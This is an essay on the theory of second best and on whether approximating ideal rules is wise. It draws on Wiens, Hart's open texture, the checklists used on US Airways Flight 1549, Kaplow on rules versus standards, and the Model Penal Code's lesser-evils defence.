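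*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens, 2015) helps show why with an example economy of three goods. A pound of apples costs $3 to produce, a pound of bananas $1 and a coconut $1.50. Apples and bananas sell at cost, but a monopolist restricts the supply of coconuts and sells them at $3. Buyers therefore treat one more coconut as worth one more pound of apples, although producers could grow two coconuts with the same resources, so people eat too many apples and too few coconuts.

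If the government cannot break the monopoly, it can still improve matters by distorting a price that is correct. The prices of apples and bananas are both correct, but suppose the government puts a small tax on apples and gives the money back to the public. Some buyers switch from apples to bananas. This does almost no harm at first, because a pound of apples and three pounds of bananas are worth about the same to buyers and cost the same to produce. Other buyers switch to coconuts, and this does real good, because a buyer who gives up a pound of apples would be satisfied with one coconut, and the resources saved are enough to grow two.

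The argument assumes that people eat coconuts instead of apples. If they mostly eat the two together, as in fruit salad, a tax on apples will also reduce coconut sales and make things worse. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, states the general lesson that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with its context.

In the theorem itself, F is the total value to maximise and G is the limit on what people can have. Fᵢ is the value that a little more of good i would add, and Gᵢ is how much of the limit it would use up. Choose one good, n, to compare the others with. In the best arrangement, every other good i satisfies

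Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

This means that the rate at which people would willingly exchange the two goods equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now suppose that good 1 cannot satisfy this condition, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is some number other than 1. In the best arrangement that remains, the other goods satisfy

Fᵢ/Fₙ = cᵢ × Gᵢ/Gₙ

The correction cᵢ depends on how the goods interact and is generally not 1. When it is not 1, the original conditions are the wrong ones to aim for, even for goods that could still meet them.

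Wiens points out that this is more surprising than Sen's example because the theorem concerns cases in which a small change in an arrangement changes its value only slightly. In such cases, getting as close as possible to the ideal seems safe. He also warns that the name "second best" is misleading, since it refers to the best arrangement available once the ideal is ruled out, which could rank forty-seventh overall.

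### From markets to moral principles

Many political philosophers took the theorem as a warning about institutions. On this reading, an imperfect society may need different laws from an ideal one, but it can keep the same principles. Wiens argues that the theorem can apply to principles too, because the mathematics works for any quantities people must trade off, not only market goods.

In his model, a society's overall value is f × e × s, where f is freedom, e is equality and s is security, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A society cannot have all three in full, because f + e²s² must equal 1. In an ideal society, freedom is about 0.67, and equality and security are each about 0.76.

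Wiens derives two kinds of principle from this ideal. Level principles state how much of each value a society should have. Ratio principles state how it should balance them. In this case, f/s should equal 2se², and f/e should equal 2es². Wiens then supposes that a society has to make f/s twice as large as the first ratio principle requires. The best society still possible also breaks the second. He concludes that if people cannot strike the ideal balance between two values, they should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between the others, even when they could achieve it.

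The theorem supports this conclusion, but the example does not illustrate it, because the two ratio principles are equivalent. Multiplying both sides of the first by s gives f = 2e²s², and multiplying both sides of the second by e gives the same equation. A society that breaks one principle therefore also breaks the other.

A simpler model avoids this problem. It keeps f × e × s as the measure of value but requires that f + e + s = 90, so the ideal is 30 of each. Suppose circumstances force the society to have exactly twice as much freedom as security.

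| Arrangement | Freedom | Equality | Security | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27,000 |
| Freedom is twice security, and equality matches security | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22,781 |
| Freedom is twice security, and equality matches freedom | 36 | 36 | 18 | 23,328 |
| Freedom is twice security, and equality matches neither | 40 | 30 | 20 | 24,000 |

Freedom and security now come as a package, which supplies two of the three numbers in the product. The society therefore does best by spending two thirds of the budget on the package and the remaining third on equality. This preserves neither the ideal's ratio of equality to security nor its ratio of equality to freedom, although the society could still preserve either one.

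Other obstacles require less surprising changes. If equality cannot rise above 20, the society should split the remaining 70 units evenly between freedom and security, which keeps the ideal balance between those two. If each unit of security takes twice as many resources, the society should have 15 units of it and leave the others at 30. Wiens makes the same distinction and criticises philosophers who cite the theorem whenever circumstances are less than ideal. The theorem gives reason to expect surprising changes only when something prevents the right balance between two values.

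Moral rules can have a similar problem when they suit a world where other people also behave ideally. In an ideal hospital, nurses sign a report of every error they make, and managers use the reports only to improve safety. If managers in a real hospital use the reports to decide whom to dismiss, a rule that nurses must sign every report may lead them to hide their errors. Anonymous reporting might then be safer, although an ideal hospital would not need it. This is only an analogy with the theorem, since nobody has specified the quantities involved, but it gives a reason to ask what else must be true for a rule taken from an ideal to work.

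### When resemblance is a good guide

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, accepts the theorem but thinks it has little bearing on whether people should try to get close to an ideal, partly because it concerns ratios, not amounts. This is supported by the table above, where the best arrangement breaks all the ideal's ratios but keeps equality at exactly the ideal level. Measured by the sum of each value's distance from 30, the best arrangement is the closest of the three to the ideal, at 20 units away, while the two that preserve a ratio are 30 and 24 units away.

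Schwarz also points out that the theorem concerns values that interact. Wiens reports that, according to later work by economists, the original conditions still hold only if the value function and the constraint are both "separable". Roughly, a good is separable if what a little more of it adds to total value does not depend on how much there is of anything else. Schwarz assumes that this is true of basic goods, which are valuable in themselves. Total value is then a sum of separate contributions:

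V = V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

If more of each basic good is also always better, Schwarz finds it plausible that the best achievable state is the one closest to the ideal. Without that second condition, the closest state may not be the best. Suppose 7 units of some good would be worth 100, but people can only reach amounts below 6. The best achievable amount might be 2, even though amounts just under 6 are closer to 7.

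Both conditions are open to question. A little more freedom is presumably worth more to people who are safe enough to use it, which suggests that freedom and security are either not separable or not basic goods. Closeness also has to mean closeness in value. Suppose each unit of good A is worth 10, each unit of good B is worth 1, and the ideal is 10 units of each. An option with 9 units of A and none of B is 11 units short of the ideal and is worth 90. An option with 5 units of A and 10 of B is only 5 units short but is worth 60. To know which option is closer in value, a person has to know how much each good contributes, and she can then compare the options directly without asking how much they resemble the ideal.

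People reason from resemblance mostly because they lack this knowledge. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, argue that such reasoning is often perfectly sensible. They compare two patients, each of whom needs two medicines but can get only one. The first patient needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. Either is better than neither, because each works independently. The second patient needs a pill for a serious heart condition and another to control that pill's debilitating side effects, so taking only one may be a bad idea.

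Sudden thresholds can also cause problems. In another of their examples, a financial adviser recommends paying an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will match it, but the saver has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, paying in the $900 is the saver's best option. If it instead makes a single payment only to people who contribute at least $1,000, the $900 earns no matching money and the saver should have kept it.

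According to Hammerton and Patra, an argument from resemblance is usually probabilistic, and its strength depends on how well the features being compared correspond to value. Weight is a good guide to the price of plain gold coins from the same foundry, and a fairly good guide to the price of gold jewellery, where craftsmanship also counts. It is a very poor guide if one item is an antique and another belonged to Princess Diana. An age limit for driving rests on an argument of this kind. Its makers infer from age that a group of people will probably drive badly, and the inference is only as good as the correspondence between age and bad driving.

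Hammerton and Patra also think that critics have sometimes blamed the method for a simpler mistake. The political philosopher Robert Goodin imagines a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If none is available, the buyer may well prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford shares two of the ideal car's three features. Hammerton and Patra reply that the Ford is closer to the Rolls-Royce only if we ignore luxury, which the buyer cares about. The example also doesn't follow from Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, because the theorem requires value to change smoothly with each feature, and value doesn't change smoothly with a car's colour.

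In *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?* (*Res Publica*, 2024), Oba makes a broader case for approximating ideals in politics. Everyone agrees that approximation can fail. Oba argues that critics must also show that it fails fairly often and that the failures are hard to avoid before they can conclude that policymakers should not rely on it, and that their examples show neither. One example is mixing red and white wine to get closer to red, which nobody who understood wine would do. Where parts of an ideal interact, as education, health and employment do, policymakers can consider them together.

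Oba recommends "sophisticated approximation", which means choosing the features that make the ideal worth having, moving towards them in small steps and learning along the way. Suppose Americans agreed that Germany's co-determination system, which gives workers a say in running companies, was ideal. They would do well to copy the workers' bargaining power, but not German punctuality. If a system's resemblance to Germany's correlated with its desirability at about 0.7, some reforms would make things worse, but Oba thinks a series of them would probably bring a large improvement. Steps towards an ideal can also make it easier to reach later, or teach people more about it. Oba treats approximation as a rule of thumb, to be suspended when there is good evidence that it will go badly.

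Oba is right that a few invented examples cannot show how often approximation fails. But the figure of 0.7 is invented too, and Oba offers no survey of past reforms to replace it. Oba also suggests that the correlations only have to "beat coin-tossing" for a society to move in the right direction over time. That is too optimistic if failures do more harm than successes do good. Six reforms that each gain 1 unit and four that each lose 5 leave a society 14 units worse off, although most of them were improvements. The comparison of the two age limits also depended on whether mistakes were counted or weighed.

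Economists have had a similar argument. Yew-Kwang Ng held that when governments can reach neither the ideal nor the true second best, the best policy under quite general conditions is to meet the ideal's conditions one at a time. Lipsey disputes this. If Ng is right, ignorance is a reason to copy the ideal, since a government that does not know whether to tax or subsidise apples may do best to leave their price at cost. That reason no longer applies once the government knows that people eat apples instead of coconuts.

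Oba's strategy works best where people can take small steps and observe the results. A legislature can raise the driving age by a year, compare the number of crashes with the number of people who can no longer get to work, and lower it again if the change was a mistake. Someone deciding how strict to be about honesty rarely gets this kind of feedback.

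## How rules fail in situations nobody foresaw

A legislature that sets a minimum driving age expects to bar some careful fifteen-year-olds, and it can weigh that loss when it chooses the limit. But if the people making a rule never think of a kind of case, they don't consider how likely or how harmful it would be, so their estimate of how well the rule will work leaves it out.

A rule is brittle if it works in the cases its makers expected but gives badly wrong answers, without warning, in other cases. A good record is weak evidence that a rule is not brittle. Suppose that in ordinary cases, people who follow a rule lose 0.2 units less, on average, than people who judge each case. But in one case in a thousand, something happens that the rule's makers never considered, and people who follow the rule lose 500 units more. Over a thousand cases, following the rule prevents about 200 units of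 loss but adds 500, so people would do better without it. Yet someone who tested the rule on 500 cases would have a 61 per cent chance of meeting no such case and so concluding that the rule beats judgement.

Rule-makers can allow for surprises in a general way, as engineers do when they build a bridge stronger than its expected load requires, but they still can't predict in which cases a rule will give the wrong result.

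### Equity and open texture

Aristotle argues in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that law has to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. Lawgivers therefore settle for a statement that is usually right, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. They also miss some cases by oversimplifying. When such a case arises, Aristotle says, a judge should correct the omission by deciding as the lawgiver would have decided if he had been present, and as he would have written the law if he had known about the case. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

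Aristotle's test gives a clearer answer when the lawgiver did not foresee a case than when he foresaw it and accepted that the rule would get it wrong. A lawgiver standing beside a licensing clerk might make an exception for a careful fifteen-year-old, or he might reply that he knew there would be such applicants and passed the law anyway. Aristotle's words "if he had known" suggest that equity is mainly for cases the lawgiver had not considered.

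The test also assumes that the lawgiver had a purpose definite enough to settle the new case. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule banning vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles plainly count as vehicles, but it is unsettled whether a child's electric toy car does, and Hart calls this kind of uncertainty open texture.

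The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that language is open-textured, and Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. Hart gives a reason to think it does. Legislators do not know every combination of facts that will arise, so their aims are partly indeterminate. The people who banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they never chose between quiet and children's enjoyment of toy cars, so a judge has no earlier decision to discover and must make one. Hart thought it would be a mistake to avoid such choices by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" for good, because legislators would then be settling new questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

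If Hart is right, a rule's background justification sometimes gives no answer for the rule to approximate. A defender of the approximation argument can reply that the ideal standard still gives an answer, because it covers everybody's interests, including the children's. But a judge who appeals to that standard has to weigh every relevant consideration, and rules are meant to make that unnecessary.

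People can at least notice when a case falls within a rule's open texture. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Hart almost certainly took his example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. The Court decided that it was not, but everyone involved could see that the wording left room for doubt. People get no such warning when a rule's words plainly apply but following them would be a mistake. Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in this debate, imagined a railway station that bans sleeping to stop people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train has clearly broken the rule, even though he is not trying to live in the station.

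### Flight 1549

In January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later the pilots landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air accidents, examined how the crew used the airline's checklist for failure of both engines.

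According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, Airbus had written the checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet. It expected engines to fail at high altitude because its aircraft do most of their flying there, and it had not considered writing a checklist for low altitude. This reasoning works if engines are equally likely to fail at any moment of a flight, but it works badly for failures caused by geese, which are a danger mainly near the ground. Someone could therefore have caught this oversight, but the pilots still had to use a checklist written for high altitude.

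Planes that lose both engines are usually high enough for the crew to have time to try restarting them, so the three-page checklist began with restarting and left ditching, or landing on water, until later. This plane was flying low. The first officer followed the checklist and spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that had never stopped burning fuel and that no pilot could have restored. The crew got through about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about ditching.

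The captain departed from the checklist's order by immediately starting the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. This kept the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling fully working. The NTSB concluded that this would not have happened if the crew had taken the steps in sequence, but also that they were right to use the checklist, which did not fully fit their situation but was the most applicable one they had. The case therefore supports departing from a rule at one point for a good reason, but gives little support to ignoring rules in an emergency.

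Less famous cases follow the same pattern. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) reviewed reports that pilots had sent to an American safety database. One crew lost hydraulic power while taxiing and turned to the hydraulic failure checklist, which was meant only for use in flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway.

### Conflict, silence and exploitation

Flight 1549 also shows how two rules can conflict. Airbus ranked its alarms because several sounding together could overload a pilot, and a warning that the ground is close suppresses a warning that the aircraft is flying too slowly. This ranking makes sense for pilots who don't realise how low they are. The pilots of Flight 1549 were coming down on purpose and had no use for the ground warnings, which still suppressed the low-speed warning they needed. The aircraft's low speed contributed to a hard landing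 that damaged the fuselage. A separate ditching checklist included a step for switching off the ground warnings, but the ditching part of the dual-engine-failure checklist omitted it, an inconsistency listed in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*.

In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), an officer had arrested a mail carrier, and a federal statute made it a crime to wilfully obstruct one. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover the arrest. Schauer's view of which rule should take priority doesn't clearly settle the case. As Greenawalt (1997) reports in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, Schauer thinks the rule dealing most directly with a situation should usually take priority if rules are to restrict officials much. But the mail statute dealt directly with mail carriers, and the law of arrest with arrests. Unforeseen cases can also arise under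 a rule for ranking other rules, as they did with the ranking of alarms.

Sometimes no rule covers the case. One pilot in Burian and Barshi's review could not retract the landing gear and found no checklist for the problem in the aircraft or the company's publications. That pilot knew guidance was missing, but gaps are harder to notice in a list of prohibitions, because people tend to assume they may do whatever the list leaves out. *Just Make a New Rule!* gives the example of lead paint, which the United States banned in 1978. The ban did not cover mercury, another toxic metal, so a manufacturer who checked a mercury paint against it would have found nothing wrong. Manufacturers went on using mercury in some paints until a further ban in 1991.

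The essay argues that such gaps are usually manageable. Paint manufacturers, for example, did not want to poison anyone. They used these metals for convenience and stopped when the law required it. Income tax is different because people dislike losing money, so they have a reason to look for a way around every new rule.

*Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) describes the "flying wedge" of early American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The formation was very effective and no rule prohibited it, but it was dangerous and made the game a dull contest of strength, so the sport banned it.

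A much more serious example is the New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. As Schauer describes the law, anyone named in a will inherited unless there had been fraud, duress or incapacity when the testator made it, and none of these exceptions applied. Even the judges in the majority agreed that the statute, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but they ruled that he could not have it.

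People who exploit the letter of a rule make it fail more often. One taxpayer in ten thousand might use a loophole by accident, but it may appear on one return in ten once accountants know about it. The rule's past record then understates how often it will fail in future. Entrenchment makes the problem worse, because a loophole is worth finding only if officials will honour it. A tax inspector who treated tax law as a set of rules of thumb would be harder to exploit, but honest taxpayers would find it harder to know what they owed.

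### Why such failures give no warning

A rule is quick to apply because it depends on a few facts and leaves out the rest. Greenawalt notes that Schauer's account of how rules go wrong includes cases in which the omitted facts turn out to matter. Those facts would show that the rule no longer fits, but someone who follows the rule as intended has no reason to look at them. The pilots of Flight 1549 knew how low they were, but the early steps of the checklist did not provide for skipping ahead at low altitude. The NTSB found that many checklists leave pilots "stuck" completing steps that are impractical in the emergency they face.

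Badea and Artus retell an example from Plato's *Republic*. A man has borrowed a knife from a friend, who comes in a rage to demand it back so that he can kill someone. The rule "return what you borrow" still plainly applies, but it leaves out the friend's state of mind, which is the reason not to follow it.

Bad results can show that a rule doesn't fit the situation, but often too late or too ambiguously to help. When an engine fails to restart, the crew can't tell from the failed attempt alone whether to try again or give up. In Burian and Barshi's review, a pilot whose landing gear would not come down carried out the same procedure six times in a row.

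Conflicts between rules are easier to notice than other failures, because a person who tries to follow both rules finds that she can't. When the facts a rule relies on no longer match its purpose, or when someone is exploiting its wording, the rule still gives a single clear answer, so a clear answer is not evidence that the rule fits the case.

### Can a set of rules include the judgement needed to apply it?

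The American philosopher Julius Moravcsik thought that writing down how to notice when a rule doesn't fit a situation could never be enough. In his view, correcting the misapplication of rules takes a sensibility that no fixed set of rules contains. *Sensibility in applied ethics* (2017) develops this view and gives the example of a girl of about ten who uses a calculator to work out the cost of carpeting a room. She puts a decimal point in the wrong place and gets far too large a number, but has no feel for what the number means.

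Adding the instruction "check that the answer is reasonable" would not help, because she doesn't know what would be reasonable. A more exact instruction, such as "start again if the answer is over $5,000", would catch this mistake but mislead her if she had to work out the cost of carpeting a hotel. An adult who knows roughly what carpets cost needs neither instruction.

Badea and Artus make a more general argument, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, that people can interpret any rule in an unlimited number of ways and that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. A second rule about how to interpret the first would need interpreting too. They conclude that people rely on values outside the rules. The rules of American football do not mention skill or flair, but these are what the game is for, and players and officials used them to decide that the flying wedge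 should be banned.

The regress shows that rules need people who already know how to use them, but not that those people must think about the values behind the rules, because shared habits of language can also fix what a rule means. Schauer says that he could understand much of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency at first reading, although he knows nothing about the subject. Similarly, a clerk can compare a date of birth with an age limit without thinking about road safety. She needs to think about road safety only to notice that a correct application of the limit would be a mistake. The more modest conclusion, closer to Moravcsik's, is that people can apply a finite set of rules to a great many cases without further judgement, but need judgement to recognise the cases in which the rules fail.

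Moral particularists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, think that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count against an act in another. For example, people's enjoyment of something is usually a reason to do it, but a crowd's enjoyment of a hanging seems to make the event worse. If every moral reason can reverse in this way, rules have a problem besides being incomplete, because even a complete record of past cases would not guarantee how a familiar fact will count in the next one.

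Chappell, in *Virtues and rules*, doubts that all reasons are so changeable. "Lying" in a game where players are supposed to deceive each other, an example particularists sometimes use, is hardly what a moral rule against lying forbids. And it is implausible that the fact that an act is torturing babies could ever count in its favour. Dancy later claims, more cautiously, that moral judgement does not depend on having a suitable stock of principles. Chappell replies that people may be able to judge without principles, just as they can drive from Mexico to Alaska in reverse, but that they are unlikely to do it well. They often reach their best judgements by asking how a principle bears on the case, as when someone thinks, "I promised to be there, but this is an emergency."

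Chappell also argues that particularists cannot avoid generality. If a set of circumstances gives one person a reason to act, exactly similar circumstances must give an exactly similar person the same reason. Every reason therefore implies a rule, and the two sides disagree only about how detailed the rules are. This is a good reply to the claim that morality contains no rules, but it gives little support to the approximation argument, which depends on rules that people can state briefly and reuse. A rule for "circumstances exactly like these" may never apply twice.

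Brad Hooker also uses his argument about trust against particularists, because other people could not tell in advance what particularists would do. Suppose a farmer asks a neighbour for help with the harvest this week and promises to help in return next week. If the neighbour knows only that the farmer will do whatever seems best at the time, and that a promise might count for nothing, she has little reason to agree. Particularists can answer that promises do nearly always count, so they would usually keep theirs. They can also say that the benefits of predictable behaviour show how people should decide, but do not settle whether the truth about right and wrong consists of principles.

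The second answer seems right, but accepting it means granting most of what the approximation argument depends on. Someone can hold that the ideal standard is too varied for any set of principles to capture and still use "keep your promises" as a decision guide, because promises matter in much the same way most of the time. But she can't be sure about the remaining cases, because she has to allow that almost any fact might matter in a new way. Predictability can still be valuable in those cases. On Flight 1549, the first officer already had the checklist out when the captain called for it 17 seconds after the geese hit. The pilots had no time to discuss every decision and worked well together partly because each knew what the other would do.

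### Does judgement also fail?

People often respond badly to surprises when they have no good rule to follow. In *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) sorted the 107 reports in the earlier review into "textbook" emergencies and others. Textbook emergencies generally involved a single fault covered by the crew's training and a good checklist.

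| | Handled well | Not handled well |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook emergency | 19 | 3 |
| Other emergency | 6 | 79 |

Crews handled 86 per cent of the textbook emergencies well, but only 7 per cent of the others. This difference does not show that rules work better than judgement. Pilots send in these reports voluntarily, so the figures may not represent emergencies in general. The non-textbook emergencies were also harder, because many involved several faults at once. And Burian and colleagues counted a response as poor when the checklists or other materials were at fault, so some of the 79 poor responses were failures of rules.

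They explain that people struggle because stress makes them concentrate on whatever seems most threatening and miss other signs. People under stress can also keep less information in mind, which makes it harder to work out a solution. Judgement helps in a new situation mainly because a person can consider facts that the rule leaves out, and stress weakens this ability when she needs it most. The captain of Flight 1549 believed that he was keeping to a safe speed, but in the last 200 feet he was flying 15 to 19 knots below the minimum that gives a proper margin against stalling.

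A fair test would put similar people in the same unexpected situation, with the same information and time. One group would have to follow the nearest rule to the letter, another would follow it but could depart from it, and a third would have no rule. The test would count the harm from bad departures as well as the benefit of good ones, since people may also see surprises that aren't there. None of these aviation studies did this, but the NTSB's simulations do show how easily a comparison can make judgement look better than it is. To reach an airport, pilots in the simulator had to turn back immediately after the bird strike. The one simulated flight that allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do failed.

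Arguments about moral rules often involve an unfair comparison of this kind. The reader sees a case in which a rule has a terrible result, with all the relevant facts stated so that the right answer is clear. Someone who actually faces the case may be frightened, misinformed or looking for an excuse. But someone deciding whether to break a promise may have a week to think and friends to ask, which are much better conditions for judgement than a falling aircraft. The famous cases are not a fair sample either. The NTSB attributed the outcome of Flight 1549 mostly to good fortune, including calm water, clear weather and nearby boats. If a crew had made equally good decisions over rough seas, the case might have been cited as evidence that pilots improvise badly.

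Some surprises are also much easier to judge than others. A low altitude, like the professor's broken leg, is easy to check and has obvious implications. The friend's rage in Plato's example is nearly as clear. Someone who thinks she has found an unforeseen reason to deceive a colleague is usually guessing how the colleague would react, and the makers of "do not lie" knew that people make such guesses.

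Rules also differ in how likely a new fact is to justify an exception. Hart observed that a rule against killing works well, even though people kill in very different circumstances, because few considerations outweigh the importance of a life. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Many things can outweigh a minor promise, such as a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Someone who thinks she has found a new exception should therefore be far more suspicious if it would permit her to kill than if it would permit her to miss the lunch.

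## Exceptions, finer rules and open standards as repairs

A restaurant whose "No dogs" sign keeps out guide dogs can change it to "No dogs except guide dogs". Listing an exception is the simplest repair for a rule that covers too much, but the exception is another rule, with errors of its own. This one leaves out dogs trained to alert deaf people, and it gives pet owners a reason to pass their dogs off as guide dogs. It may even make the sign stricter for hearing dogs. A waiter could suppose that the owner wrote "No dogs" without thinking about assistance dogs, but the new wording implies that the owner did think about them and allowed only one kind.

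Listed exceptions also help only with cases that someone has thought of, so they reduce the over-inclusion a rule's makers already know about but do little about brittleness.

### Finer categories

Instead of adding exceptions, rule-makers can divide cases more finely. A legislature could replace its single driving age with a learner's permit at fifteen, a licence for daytime driving at sixteen and a full licence at eighteen. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow points out that finer categories usually take more work to draft, learn and enforce, and that they improve behaviour only if people find out which category applies to them.

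Suppose a law puts two chemicals in one category. Releasing a barrel of the mild one does 10 units of harm, releasing a barrel of the severe one does 90, and the fine for either is the average, 50. A firm that would gain 30 by releasing the mild chemical will not release it, although the gain is larger than the harm. A firm that would gain 70 by releasing the severe one will release it, although the harm is larger than the gain. Separate fines of 10 and 90 correct both mistakes, as long as the firms know what is in their barrels.

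Now suppose that half of all barrels hold each chemical and that a test costs 5. With separate fines, a firm that would gain less than 20 from a release does best not to release the barrel, and one that would gain more than 80 does best to release it untested and risk the higher fine. Only the firms in between will pay for the test. Kaplow concludes that detailed law can be worth having even if most people ignore it. Few drivers know which roads are closed to hazardous cargo, but this doesn't matter as long as the firms that carry such cargo know. High spending on compliance may mean that the law's distinctions affect what many people ought to do, rather than that the law is too detailed.

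The case for detailed rules is weaker when a court has to draw the distinctions. A firm can skip the test when the answer would not change its decision, but the court can't identify those firms, so it may have to investigate every time. Moral categories have a different weakness. Someone who accepts "do not lie, except for harmless lies" has to classify her own lie, and she usually wants it to be harmless.

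### Giving a law its content before or after people act

An open standard such as "do not release hazardous substances" avoids listing the substances in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow compares such standards with rules by when someone decides what the law requires. A lawmaker writing a rule decides most of this before people act, for example by studying chemicals and publishing a list, while a court applying an open standard decides it afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, while open standards tend to cost more each time someone has to work out what they require.

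Suppose a rule costs 1,000,000 to draft and 10 per use, while an open standard costs 100,000 to draft and 100 per use. For n uses, the two cost the same when

1,000,000 + 10n = 100,000 + 100n

which gives n = 10,000.

| Uses | Cost of the rule | Cost of the open standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,010,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 10,100,000 |

A law is used whenever someone works out what it requires, so the number of court cases can be a poor guide to how often it is used. Thousands of dry cleaners may consult a rule about solvents every week and never end up in court. Without the rule, each would have to investigate the same solvents. If hardly anyone handles a chemical, the lawmaker may do better to wait until a case arises before investigating it.

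Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how complicated the law should be. Both rules and standards can be simple or complex, as laws about chemicals show.

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Content given before people act | "Release no mercury" | A list of 400 chemicals, with a limit for each |
| Content given afterwards | A court considers only whether the chemical was poisonous | A court weighs the poison, the amount, the river and the alternatives |

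Replacing a rule with an open standard does not automatically bring back the considerations the rule left out, because someone has to examine them in each case, and often nobody does. A court hearing a small negligence claim will not commission expert studies or consider everything that might matter. A tax code, by contrast, covers far more detail than a jury would consider if asked to decide what a taxpayer should fairly pay. People who complain that rules are crude are often comparing a simple rule with a complex open standard.

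Even when a court looks closely at a case, it may not improve anyone's behaviour, because people can follow only what they can find out beforehand. Suppose judges applying "drive with reasonable care" make fine allowances for rain, traffic and road width. If drivers cannot predict these allowances, they will drive as they would have under a cruder standard. A plain speed limit may bring their behaviour closer to what the judges want. But if everyone knows that courts will follow a published study of safe speeds, Kaplow would treat the open standard as in effect a rule.

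Kaplow adds that some uncertainty may be worth keeping where people exploit the letter of the law, as tax evaders do. The comparison of costs also leaves out the quality of the decisions. The cheaper form may be worse if the court is biased or the lawmaker is badly informed.

### Situations too rare to draft for

Kaplow's analysis implies that drafting a rule in advance is least worthwhile when situations are rare and varied. With the figures above, a rule for something that will happen five times costs an extra 900,000 to draft and saves only 450 in use. A legislature that leaves out such cases may therefore be using its effort sensibly, even if it could have foreseen some of them.

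Rare situations can be common taken together. If there are 10,000 independent kinds of oddity, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising in any case, almost one case in ten will involve at least one. Each is too rare to justify its own rule, but a single open standard can cover them all. This is probably the best argument for adding a phrase such as "unless there is a good reason not to" to an otherwise strict rule.

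An open standard lets people use their judgement but doesn't improve it. The pilots of Flight 1549 had a few minutes, and any decision they had to work out from first principles used up some of that time. If each use of the open standard costs 1,000,000 instead of 100, because a slow or mistaken decision may kill people, a single expected use justifies drafting a rule. The rarity of a situation is a reason not to draft a rule for it only if people will have time to think or little is at stake.

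Courts can also make an open standard more definite as they decide cases. Kaplow describes a precedent as partly converting an open standard into a rule, but doubts that waiting for one is usually a good way to learn. People go without guidance in the meantime, and the case supplies only one example, when the government could have commissioned a study years earlier. This objection is strong when lawmakers already know what the question is, but they can't study a question nobody has thought of until a case raises it.

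### An override for emergencies

Lawmakers can also keep a strict rule and add a general defence for people who break it to prevent something worse. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, has a "choice of evils" defence in section 3.02, often called the lesser-evils defence. According to *Justification*, an encyclopedia article on necessity, the Code has been a template for many criminal statutes. Its defence has four main conditions:

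1. The person believes that the act is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to himself or someone else.
2. That harm is greater than the one that the law defining the offence is meant to prevent.
3. Neither the Code nor any other law defining the offence has an exception or defence for the specific situation.
4. The legislature has not otherwise plainly shown that it meant to rule the defence out.

A fifteen-year-old who drives a bleeding parent to hospital probably meets these conditions if she believes that no ambulance will come in time. She is trying to prevent a death, while the age limit is meant to prevent accidents, which are much less certain on one short journey. When a court compares these harms, it returns to the rule's background justification, but it does so only after someone has claimed that breaking the rule was necessary.

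The last two conditions stop people from reopening questions that the legislature has settled. In a case summarised in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302*, the court held that a defendant was not entitled to have the jury consider the choice-of-evils defence, because the state's code already had a defence for his situation, self-defence. If the court had ruled differently, anyone who failed to meet the detailed conditions of self-defence could have tried again under the general choice-of-evils defence.

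Carolina Academic Press's *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the judge or jury, not the person who breaks the law, decides at trial which harm is greater, although the Code does not specify whether the judge or the jury should do so. Someone who burns down a laboratory because he thinks a mouse's life is worth more than a building cannot rely on his own ranking. On whether the act was necessary, however, the Code starts from what the person believed.

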